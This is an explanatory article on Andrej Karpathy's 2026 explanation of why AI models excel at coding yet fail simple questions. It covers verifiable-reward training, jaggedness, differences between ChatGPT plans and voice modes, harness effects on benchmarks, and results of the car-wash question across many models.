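# Why AI models excel at coding yet fail everyday questions: Andrej Karpathy's explanation examined

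## What Karpathy said and the terms he used

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing. By early 2026, programmers were describing how they handed these models days of work and got back a program that ran, while other people were sharing videos of a chatbot failing a question that hardly any adult would miss. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued on the social network X that both reports are accurate, and tried to explain why. He revised parts of the explanation later that month and returned to the subject in October.

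Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI in 2015. He left to run AI at Tesla, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company, Eureka Labs, according to a profile in Fortune (2026). He coined "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. When he wrote the April post, he worked for neither of the companies whose products he praised, but on 19 May he joined one of them, Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), his job there includes helping to launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its core knowledge.

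### The post of 9 April 2026

On 9 April (10 April in some time zones), Karpathy responded to one sentence from an account called staysaasy, which said that how much AI awes you is "perfectly correlated with how much you use AI to code". The account's owners have engineering backgrounds and write Stay SaaSy, a blog about building product and engineering teams. They gave no data, and "perfectly" is surely a joke, but even a loose correlation would need explaining. Coders may use better products than other people do, they may ask for the kind of work that models do best, or people who already admire AI may be the ones who take up coding with it. Karpathy argued for the first two explanations and did not discuss the third.

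Karpathy began with what he called "recency and tier of use". Many people, he thought, had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and let it shape their view of AI too much. A free tier is the version of a product that a company offers without payment, usually with a weaker model or tighter limits: anyone who opens ChatGPT and never subscribes is using it. His example of a weak product was Advanced Voice Mode, the feature that lets people hold a spoken conversation with ChatGPT. In viral videos it fumbled the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash. (The car has to come along, so the answer is to drive, however short the distance.)

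He contrasted this with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both run on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples for that spring. Both products let a model act as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a computer terminal. An agent fixing a bug, for example, opens the relevant file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions is called the harness. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, and the same model that edits files inside one of them can also answer questions in an ordinary chat window.

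Karpathy's second issue was that, even for people who pay $200 a month, much of what the best models can do is "peaky", with the peaks in highly technical areas. He wrote that typical requests for search, writing or advice had not seen the most dramatic gains, and gave one technical and one commercial cause.

The technical cause is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. A computer can score code automatically by running unit tests, which are small checks, written by programmers, that one piece of a program does what it should. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For example, a model might attempt the same equation a hundred times, and the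 training strengthens whatever led to the right number. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) had already credited RLVR with most of that year's progress.

An essay has no unit test, but developers can have another language model, called a model judge, grade it. A model judge might, for instance, score two letters of condolence for warmth. Later in April, Karpathy spoke at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia. In the edited transcript, published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he allows that "a council of LLM judges" could produce something reasonable even for writing. He also says that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, but that some things are harder to make checkable than others.

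Karpathy's commercial explanation is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of a developer's staff works on improving models' technical abilities. "The goldmines are elsewhere", he wrote of everyday uses. This cause is separate from the technical one, and one can apply without the other. For example, a computer can mark a crossword as easily as it can run a unit test, but few companies would pay much for a better crossword solver.

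Both causes depend on an assumption Karpathy did not state, that transfer is limited, at least between technical and everyday tasks. Transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that comes from training on other tasks. An example would be a model getting better at planning a wedding because it had practised on programming exercises. If transfer were strong enough, it would hardly matter that companies concentrate on code, because the wedding plans would improve too.

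He then sorted people into two groups who are "speaking past each other". One group laughs at the mistakes of free or outdated models. The other both pays for Codex or Claude Code and uses it professionally, in programming, mathematics or research. People in this second group suffer most from what he called "AI Psychosis", a half-joking name for being overwhelmed by recent progress, and they take the speed of improvement and its consequences for computer security more seriously. Karpathy is one of them. In March, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that in December 2025 he went from writing 80% of his code himself to writing 20%, with an agent doing the rest, and that he had barely typed a line since. He therefore describes the enthusiasts from his own experience and the people laughing from what he saw in his feed.

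Many people fall outside both groups, such as someone who pays $200 a month and asks for help with a cover letter, or a student learning to program on a free plan. Such cases are useful for testing the explanation because they separate the effect of the product from the effect of the task. Karpathy touched on one in a follow-up that mentioned OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a calendar, browse the web and send messages for its user. Someone had told him that OpenClaw caused such a stir because it gave a large non-technical public its first experience of the latest agentic models. This is a second-hand anecdote, but if it is right, a better product changed people's opinions without any change in their line of work.

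### Two puzzles that the headlines merged

Karpathy closed the post by contrasting two products. He wrote that Advanced Voice Mode will fumble the silliest questions, while the top paid version of Codex will work for an hour and restructure a whole code base, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The contrast is not paradoxical, because the voice feature ran on a much older and weaker model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out when he quoted the passage on 10 April.

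The harder puzzle is why the same model can excel at coding and fail an everyday question. In a post of 30 April, Karpathy (2026) asked how "a single artifact" could coherently refactor a 100,000-line code base (reorganise the code without changing what it does) and also tell you to walk to the car wash. He had made the same point at Sequoia, saying that even state-of-the-art models may recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because it is close. On 9 April he had used the car wash question as an example of what a free voice product gets wrong, but by the end of the month he was using it as an example of what the best models get wrong. A viral video of voice mode is evidence only for the earlier claim.

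Access to products can explain the contrast between voice mode and Codex, but not a contrast within one model, because the same subscription provides both the refactoring and the bad advice. Reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate working a model does before it answers, complicates the comparison. On a low setting a model may answer the car wash question at once, while on a higher one it may first write out several steps, one of which may mention the car. Karpathy described this "thinking time" in his 2025 review as a new knob for controlling capability. Comparing an hour of work on a code base with a one-second reply may therefore be unfair even when both come from the same model, because some of the gap could come from the setting.

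The technical cause also fits the car wash question poorly, because the question has a right answer that a very short program could check. A shortage of verifiable rewards explains why models improve slowly at writing and advice, which are hard to score, but not why they fail a riddle that is easy to score. Karpathy needs the commercial cause to explain that failure. He told the Sequoia audience that many checkable tasks probably never make it into training because ability at them is not economically useful enough, and he summarized his view as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". In the post of 30 April he added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the account. His complaint about everyday use therefore covers both slow progress on work that is hard to score and errors on easily scored questions that developers may never have thought worth including in training.

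Press coverage blurred most of this. According to The Decoder's headline, "LLMs" in general excel at code and choke on casual questions, and this is not a contradiction. That reads as though one system did both, although the article quotes the passage about two products. The article does later explain verifiable rewards properly, though. Four days after the post, Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) used only the part about the free tier. It divided the public into power users, doubters and resisters, and described the doubters as people who "aren't using its full capabilities".

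This shorter version, which contrasts free products with frontier ones, is half of what Karpathy wrote. In his full argument, whether paying for a frontier product would convince a doubter depends on what the doubter wants help with, whereas the shorter version implies that paying would be enough. A programmer who moved from the free tier to Codex would see an enormous difference. Someone who wanted advice on a quarrel with a landlord would also get a newer model, but Karpathy thought progress in that area had been less dramatic.

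### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Karpathy called this pattern "peaky" on 9 April, but the usual term is jaggedness. A jagged model performs at an expert level on some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. For example, it may prove a theorem and then miscount the letters in a word.

The term goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that the journal *Organization Science* published in March 2026. In the paper, "frontier" means the border between what AI can and cannot do, which differs from its meaning in "frontier model". The border is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. The researchers gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short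 introduction to writing prompts.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, on an assignment about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints buried in interview notes. Of those without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The model handled the numbers but missed the hint, and consultants, who had not been warned which kind of task they were facing, tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. The experiment measured people working with a model, not the model alone, so part of the drop in accuracy came from misplaced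 trust.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) turns this last point into economic theory. It argues that an AI system's usefulness depends on its average quality and on whether users can find the "pockets" where it is reliable and avoid the "holes" where it isn't. A high average helps little if users can't tell whether their next question will fall in a pocket or a hole.

Karpathy used the word in a 2024 post titled *Jagged Intelligence*. He presented the term as his own, although the study of consultants had used "jagged" the year before. He gave examples of models failing at simple tasks. A leading model answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and some that could recognise thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

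Those failures are in the past and don't show how models behave in late 2026. Karpathy told the Sequoia audience that the best-known letter-counting question, the number of r's in "strawberry", "has now been patched". The word "patched" leaves some room for doubt, since a developer can fix the answer to one famous question without fixing the weakness it exposed.

Karpathy's explanation of the unevenness has changed more than his description of it. In 2024 he mainly blamed a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know, and he expected better methods in the later stages of training to supply it. By December 2025 he was linking the peaks to verifiable rewards, and in April 2026 he added money as a factor. RLVR cannot have created the unevenness, because GPT-4 was already misleading consultants in 2023 and ChatGPT-4o was miscounting letters in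 mid-2024. Karpathy dates the first demonstration of an RLVR model to late 2024 and says the method became a major stage of training in 2025. It may well be the reason that the highest peaks since then have been in code and mathematics.

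## How free, paid and voice versions of the same product differ

ChatGPT is the name of several products, so two people can send it the same question on the same day and get answers from different models, one that replies at once and another that works for several minutes. Karpathy's first explanation depends on these differences.

### From question to answer

The user's plan mostly determines which model they get. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that free accounts in August could use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. Smaller models cost less to run and tend to make more mistakes. An old model has an early knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, so if you ask it about a tax allowance, it may give you the figure from two years ago unless it searches the web.

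The product then has to set how much reasoning effort the question gets. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it left this to a router, software that switches to deeper reasoning when a question seems to need it (Fortune, 2025). A router goes wrong on questions that are harder than they look, and the car wash question looks very easy because it is short and chatty.

OpenAI soon removed the router for most users. On 11 December 2025 it ended automatic switching on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant the default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users could still select reasoning manually, and subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. The Decoder pointed to the cost of reasoning models, while OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the standard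 chat. So when Karpathy wrote his post in April, free users who kept the default settings got a quick answer to every question.

In August 2026 OpenAI added a Think button for free users and a slider for Plus and Pro users (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users now make most of the decision that the router used to make, and they can make it just as badly. Usage limits can also override their choice. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the strongest chat model, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, and the same question may then get a worse answer than it would have earlier in the week.

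Everything the harness supplies, including search results, uploaded files and the earlier part of the conversation, has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In mid-2026, OpenAI set the window for GPT-5.5 Instant at 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus and 128,000 for Pro. (A token is a piece of a word, and 16,000 of them make roughly 12,000 English words.) Paid users who switched to the reasoning version got 256,000 or more. If a free user pastes a long lease into the smallest window, the answer may miss a clause near the end, even if the model would have understood it.

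The harness also affects what happens after the first attempt. In an ordinary chat, the first attempt is usually the answer. An agent can test its work and try again, so a mistake that would have spoiled a chat reply only delays the agent by a minute.

### What each ChatGPT plan includes

The table shows how these steps differed by plan in late October 2026. The information comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT release notes* and *ChatGPT Voice* help page, except for the price of Go, which comes from Engadget.

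| | Free | Go ($8 a month) | Plus ($20) | Pro ($100 and up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in chat | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" setting |
| Reasoning | Think button | Think button | Instant, Medium, High | Instant to Extra High, and "Pro" |
| Voice model | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | GPT-Live-1.1 | GPT-Live-1.1 |
| Voice time per day | Limited | 3 hours | 3 hours | 15 hours, or unlimited at $200 |
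| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | Choice includes GPT-6 Astra | Choice includes GPT-6 Astra |

According to OpenAI's release notes, Free and Go users move to GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but OpenAI's help page on models still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them.

Paying does not always buy a better model. ChatGPT Go subscribers mainly get higher limits on features such as image generation, file uploads and data analysis, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, and they get the same model as free users. Free users of Codex, meanwhile, get GPT-5.6 Terra, which is a size up from GPT-5.6 Luna, so a student on the free plan may have a larger model for programming homework than for everything else. This complicates Karpathy's picture of free users as people who never use the good coding tools, although their Codex allowance is too small for the long unattended jobs he described.

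### How many people turn reasoning on

The best-known figures are from August 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying it had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The rise came within days of the router's launch, and the Decoder credits the router with it. Before then, hardly any free users had been choosing reasoning themselves. OpenAI removed the router for free users four months later, which probably undid some of the increase.

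OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compares how much reasoning Plus subscribers used, measured in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. All of these subscribers had the same access to reasoning, but the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as much as the typical subscriber. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 14% had never used reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that only a small fraction of users regularly turn it on.

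OpenAI published the January document to promote a programme that encourages governments to spread the use of AI, so it had a reason to stress how much people were missing. Some of the gap is also sensible, since a person who wants a pancake recipe loses nothing by skipping the reasoning. But the comparison within Plus shows that a subscription alone doesn't give people the experience Karpathy was describing, because the median subscriber was paying for a good deal of capability and not using it.

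Companies are similarly split in their use of agents. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the text that OpenAI's enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. That share measures text rather than users, and a single agent running overnight can produce more text than a whole department of chat users. In the top tenth of firms by usage, the average active user generated 8.3 times as much output as at a typical firm, up from 2.6 times in January. No update to Altman's daily share seems to be public for the months since free users got the Think button.

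### Why voice mode fell behind

Willison asked Advanced Voice Mode for its knowledge cutoff, and it answered April 2024. He concluded that it ran on an old model, "a GPT-4o era model". GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model in mid-2024. A model's statements about its own training are weak evidence, but other reports support his conclusion. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade* noted that voice still ran on a different model when text chats had moved to GPT-5.1. In July 2026, OpenAI executives acknowledged that the lack of a link to the latest text models had been a limitation, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

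Large models are harder to use for voice because people expect spoken answers so quickly. Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that people in conversation switch speakers in a fraction of a second. Someone reading a screen can tolerate twenty seconds of "thinking", but on a call that much silence sounds like a dropped connection. Larger models generally take longer to produce each word, and models that reason before answering also delay the first word. Older voice systems lost time before the model started, too, because separate software had to judge whether the user had finished speaking or only paused.

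Cost also favors smaller models. Voice typically uses more tokens than text and costs more to run, according to Axios, which makes a large model expensive to offer for free.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of its voice feature. The original voice mode chained three models together: one turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. This was slow and lost information, but OpenAI could use any text model in the middle, and as late as July 2026 its demonstration of this "Standard" mode used GPT-5.5 Instant. Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that took in sound and produced sound. Conversation became smoother, but OpenAI could no longer simply swap in a new text model, so for a while the older voice mode had access to a newer model. This design probably explains much of the neglect that Karpathy noticed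 when he called the feature "slightly orphaned".

OpenAI replaced the system with GPT-Live on 8 July 2026, three months after Karpathy's post. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes questions that need a search or more reasoning to a frontier model in the background while continuing the conversation. The background model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI said it would switch to newer frontier models as it released them. In October, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip, and it is due to retire both Standard and Advanced voice on 11 December. Willison (2026) found the new voice mode "very impressive", having mostly given up on the old one because its model was too weak to brainstorm with.

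Karpathy's example is out of date, though some of the reasons behind it still apply. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 does substantially better than Advanced Voice Mode on expert-level science questions and on finding obscure facts online, but neither task is much like answering a riddle about a car wash. The stronger model, which runs in the background, can help only if the voice model passes the question on, and the voice model may not do so if the question looks trivial. The router had the same problem. Uberti and Malkani also say that they adjusted the background model's reasoning effort and output limits to get results back sooner. At launch, the free version of GPT-Live passed its harder questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, and only the Medium and High settings used the reasoning version.

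Voice mode does not fully explain these failures. In *The Car Wash Test*, the blogger thinkingaides describes seeing a voice app get the car wash question wrong on YouTube. The blogger suspected the voice mode and typed the question instead, but ChatGPT still got it wrong. Most people who use ChatGPT also do not talk to it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week used voice or dictation, and in August that ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users.

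### One request sent to three products

Suppose a tenant thinks a heating bill is too high and wants to check it. The lease, a long PDF, explains how the building divides the cost among its flats, and a spreadsheet holds a year of meter readings.

A tenant who asks the free voice assistant will probably read out the total and describe the lease from memory. The assistant can search for local energy prices and look at a photo of the bill, but it cannot fetch files from the tenant's ChatGPT library. If the tenant forgets to mention that top-floor flats pay a smaller share, the answer will be wrong however good the model is.

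In a free text chat, the tenant can upload the lease and the spreadsheet, within the file limits, and press Think. The model then has the lease's actual wording. It may still misread a column of the spreadsheet, and the tenant can easily miss the mistake if they don't press Think or don't ask the model to show its sums.

A paid agent such as Codex can open both files, write a short program that adds up the readings, apply the formula from the lease and compare the result with the bill. If the total is far too low, the agent can look for the cause, find that the March readings are missing, and run the calculation again. It can then draft a letter with the figures attached.

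The tenant might also ask whether to complain now or wait until the landlord has renewed the lease. The agent has far less of an advantage on this question. It can check what the lease says about renewal, but it can't catch bad advice by noticing an absurd result in a calculation.

### How much depends on the model, the effort and the harness

A voice assistant and Codex differ in many ways at once. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of each difference by keeping most other factors constant, mainly on coding tasks, because these are easy to score.

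*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gathers results from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for a model to fix. With one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the share of bugs fixed from 49.0% to 73.2%. With another, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. Changing only the harness moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results between 33.6% and 53.6%, a 20-point range nearly as large as the 24-point gains from switching to newer and larger models. Results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, which suggests that stronger models depend less on a well-designed harness.

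That pattern has large exceptions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. The paper argues that developers should have to disclose their harness, so it collects the most striking cases, but drops of half or more with no change to the model are hard to dismiss. More tools don't always help, though. In another of the paper's cases, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from fifteen to two.

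The best recent test found that the harness had almost no effect on success overall. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three harnesses each. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, and it was 1.7 points. Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one harness than in the other two. Across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%. The test compared only a few capable models, and the model's share would surely have been much larger if it had included the model behind the old voice mode. The harness did affect cost, as Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

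These results are consistent with each other if most competent coding harnesses are now about equally good, but an unsuitable one still makes the results much worse. A plain chat window cannot open the user's files or run the tests, so it is less suitable for restructuring a code base than anything in these experiments. The experiments therefore probably understate what a programmer gains by moving from chat to Codex.

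Outside coding, the evidence is more mixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The figure was 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 for a test of using websites, with wide margins of error. *Mingbird* (2026) summarises a comparison by Starace, which found that the harness could move one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. *BankerToolBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 investment-banking tasks in three harnesses and found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules. One model got 93.6% of cases right when the harness included a reviewer and 82.1% when the model had to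 search for the rules, while another model showed no significant effect.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far newer model, handled 15 simulated customer-service requests to a shop. GPT-4o completed ten in its best harness and six in its worst, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed eleven and eight. The older model thus did better in its best harness than the newer one did in its worst, although with 15 requests a difference of two could easily be luck.

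Reasoning effort has the least evidence of the three, because few comparisons change only the effort. The length of a model's working is a poor substitute. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, failed attempts typically contained 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, presumably because models keep going on problems they can't solve.

For everyday factual questions, the age of the model seems to matter more than the price of the plan. When OpenAI tested financial, medical and legal prompts, answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid one. OpenAI was testing its own products on prompts it had chosen, but the results still support Karpathy's point about people who tried ChatGPT in 2025 and haven't tried it since more than his point about people who don't pay.

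None of these experiments can show how much of the gap between the old voice mode and Codex came from the model, its effort level or the harness, because the two products differed in all three. The harness matters little for the car wash question, which requires no files to open or tests to run, so any difference in the answers would come mainly from the model and its effort level.

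## Whether the best models still fail easy questions

The car wash question is an easy way to test whether a better model, or more reasoning, gets rid of silly mistakes. It began on the social network Mastodon in February 2026, where a user called Kévin reported that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) retells this story and reports that an app called InterviewMate answered "drive", although every model its developers tried on its own answered "walk". The app gives its model several layers of instructions, including a framework for reasoning. Instructions are part of the harness, so a harness can change the answer even when the question requires no tools.

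### Fifty-three models, asked once and then ten times

Within days of the Mastodon post, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, tested the question on 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. Opper used no system prompt, the instructions a developer normally puts before a user's question. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

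Opper then asked every model ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4 answered correctly all ten times. Two models scored 8, GPT-5 scored 7, 12 scored between 1 and 6, and 33 scored 0.

Newer or more expensive models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 0, worse than the older GPT-5, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and very cheap model, had a perfect score and beat most of the others. Anthropic's results fit better with the idea that more expensive models do better, since Opus 4.6 was the only one of its nine models to score above 0 in the ten runs.

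This comparison is harder to interpret because Opper left every model on its provider's default settings, which differ in how much reasoning they allow, as they do between ChatGPT plans. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. GPT-5.2 might also have done better on a higher setting. But reasoning didn't guarantee a correct answer, as Kimi K2 Thinking got 2 out of 10 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro got 0.

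The models' explanations were odder than their scores. Most wrong answers justified walking the 50 metres as quick, cheap and green. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that you might need the car for an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Sonar Pro answered "drive" in four runs, which Opper counted as correct, but its reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

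Many people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the scores in the same article it beats 46, because the other seven answered correctly at least eight times out of ten.

With 10,000 answers, the sampling error is below one percentage point. Careless clicking is a bigger worry, since respondents had two buttons and no particular reason to think. If everyone who didn't understand the question had picked a button at random, a result of 71.5% would mean only 43% had understood it. The figure also doesn't show how consistently one person would answer. Someone who has realised that the car has to be there will presumably say "drive" every time, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same prompt.

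### What ten tries can establish

A model that answers correctly 70% of the time will usually pass a single test, but if each try is independent, its chance of passing ten in a row is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). This is why a model can look right in one person's screenshot and wrong in another's. Perplexity's Sonar was right on Opper's first try and then wrong on all ten repeats. GLM-4.7 failed the single test and then got six out of ten.

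A score of ten out of ten doesn't show that a model is always right, since a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of ten straight passes. A model that is right about 74% of the time (the tenth root of 0.05) would have a 5% chance. Opper's five perfect models are therefore probably right more than 74% of the time, but the test can't show much more than that. By the same reasoning, a score of 0 only makes a true rate above 26% unlikely.

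GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Wunderlich's remark that it was about as reliable as the average human fairly describes those ten answers, but it is a very loose estimate of the model's reliability beyond them. Ten runs of one sentence also don't show how a model would perform on the same problem worded differently.

In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a newer set of answers published by June 2026, 22 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive", with one answer from each. GPT-5.5 answered "drive", while GPT-5.4 answered "walk". Claude Opus 4.6 answered "drive", but its successor, Opus 4.7, answered "walk". Grok 4, which passed all ten runs in February, answered "walk" this time. Either its ten passes were partly luck or something in the set-up had changed, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Reasoning again made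 a difference within a family, as Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast both answered "drive" with reasoning and "walk" without it.

By then the question was famous, which makes it a poor test. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, answers correctly in June but also identifies the question as a known benchmark called the "car wash test". A model trained on the February discussion might get it right from memory, so a right answer is less informative than a wrong one.

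At Sequoia's AI Ascent in late April, Karpathy said that even state-of-the-art models may tell you to walk, which is true of some of them. That spring, Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In Opper's poll, GPT-5.4, on whatever setting Opper gave it, wrongly answered "walk", while Opus 4.6 correctly answered "drive".

Paying for a frontier model did not always prevent the mistake, so at least part of the cause must lie in how models work or how developers train them.

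### Why models answer "walk"

The obvious explanation is that models have learned a rule of thumb, "short distance, so walk", and apply it in the wrong places. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Says Walk* by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and measured the probability each model gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its next word. The score was the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one in favour of walking, and 13.8 means about a million to one.

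Six of the seven models preferred walking for all six phrasings of the car wash question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across the three errands, the six models were right 9 times out of 108.

Li and colleagues then tested the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. Walking makes sense if the coffee shop is nearby, but washing a car requires bringing it, whatever the distance. If that requirement determined a model's answer, its car wash score would stay on the "drive" side and be the same at every distance. This was not true of any model. The car wash scores fell with distance in nearly the same curve as the coffee shop scores, only lower.

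Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres, so the car had some effect. But the model did not prefer driving until the distance reached 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need to bring the car worked like a modest extra reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh.

GPT-OSS-120B, the seventh model, favoured driving for all six phrasings, but this doesn't show that it understood the question. Its curve had the same shape as the others. Its scores favoured walking less in general, at only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the usual shift towards driving caused by the car was enough to change its answer. These scores come from the first word of an answer, with no written reasoning before it. When Opper let the same model write out its reasoning, it was right once in ten tries.

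The researchers also masked parts of the question, either blanking them out or replacing them. Changing the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the errand had smaller and less consistent effects. In the six models that said walk, distance had between 8.7 and 38 times the effect of the errand when the replacements contradicted the original (100 kilometres instead of 100 metres, buying a coffee instead of washing the car), but only 1.2 to 19 times the effect when the replacements were vague. Because a hundred kilometres is a more extreme replacement than buying a coffee, Li and colleagues treat the masking results as a rough indication and rely on the distance curves.

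Models can fail these questions even when they have the relevant knowledge about car washes. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, found an average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, and also attributes the failures to models not bringing up knowledge they have. Wu, Xue and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that might prompt a calculation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway on 44% of the items. When the researchers asked models about the underlying fact without the distracting task, the models often answered correctly.

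The best of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided only 54.8% of the traps. This doesn't estimate how often it fails in daily use, because they kept the items that made a strong model fail and rewrote the ones it got right. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by ten points on these traps, but Opus 4.6 did better on the car wash question in Opper's June poll, so that question alone is a poor guide to which model has more common sense.

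### When "drive" is the right answer for the wrong reason

A model can answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must come along, or because it favors driving in general. If the question is changed to walking or driving to the same car wash to buy a gift card, a model that worked out the reason should switch to "walk", while one that favors driving will still answer "drive". Opper didn't include a question like this, so Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score in February could have come from either kind of model.

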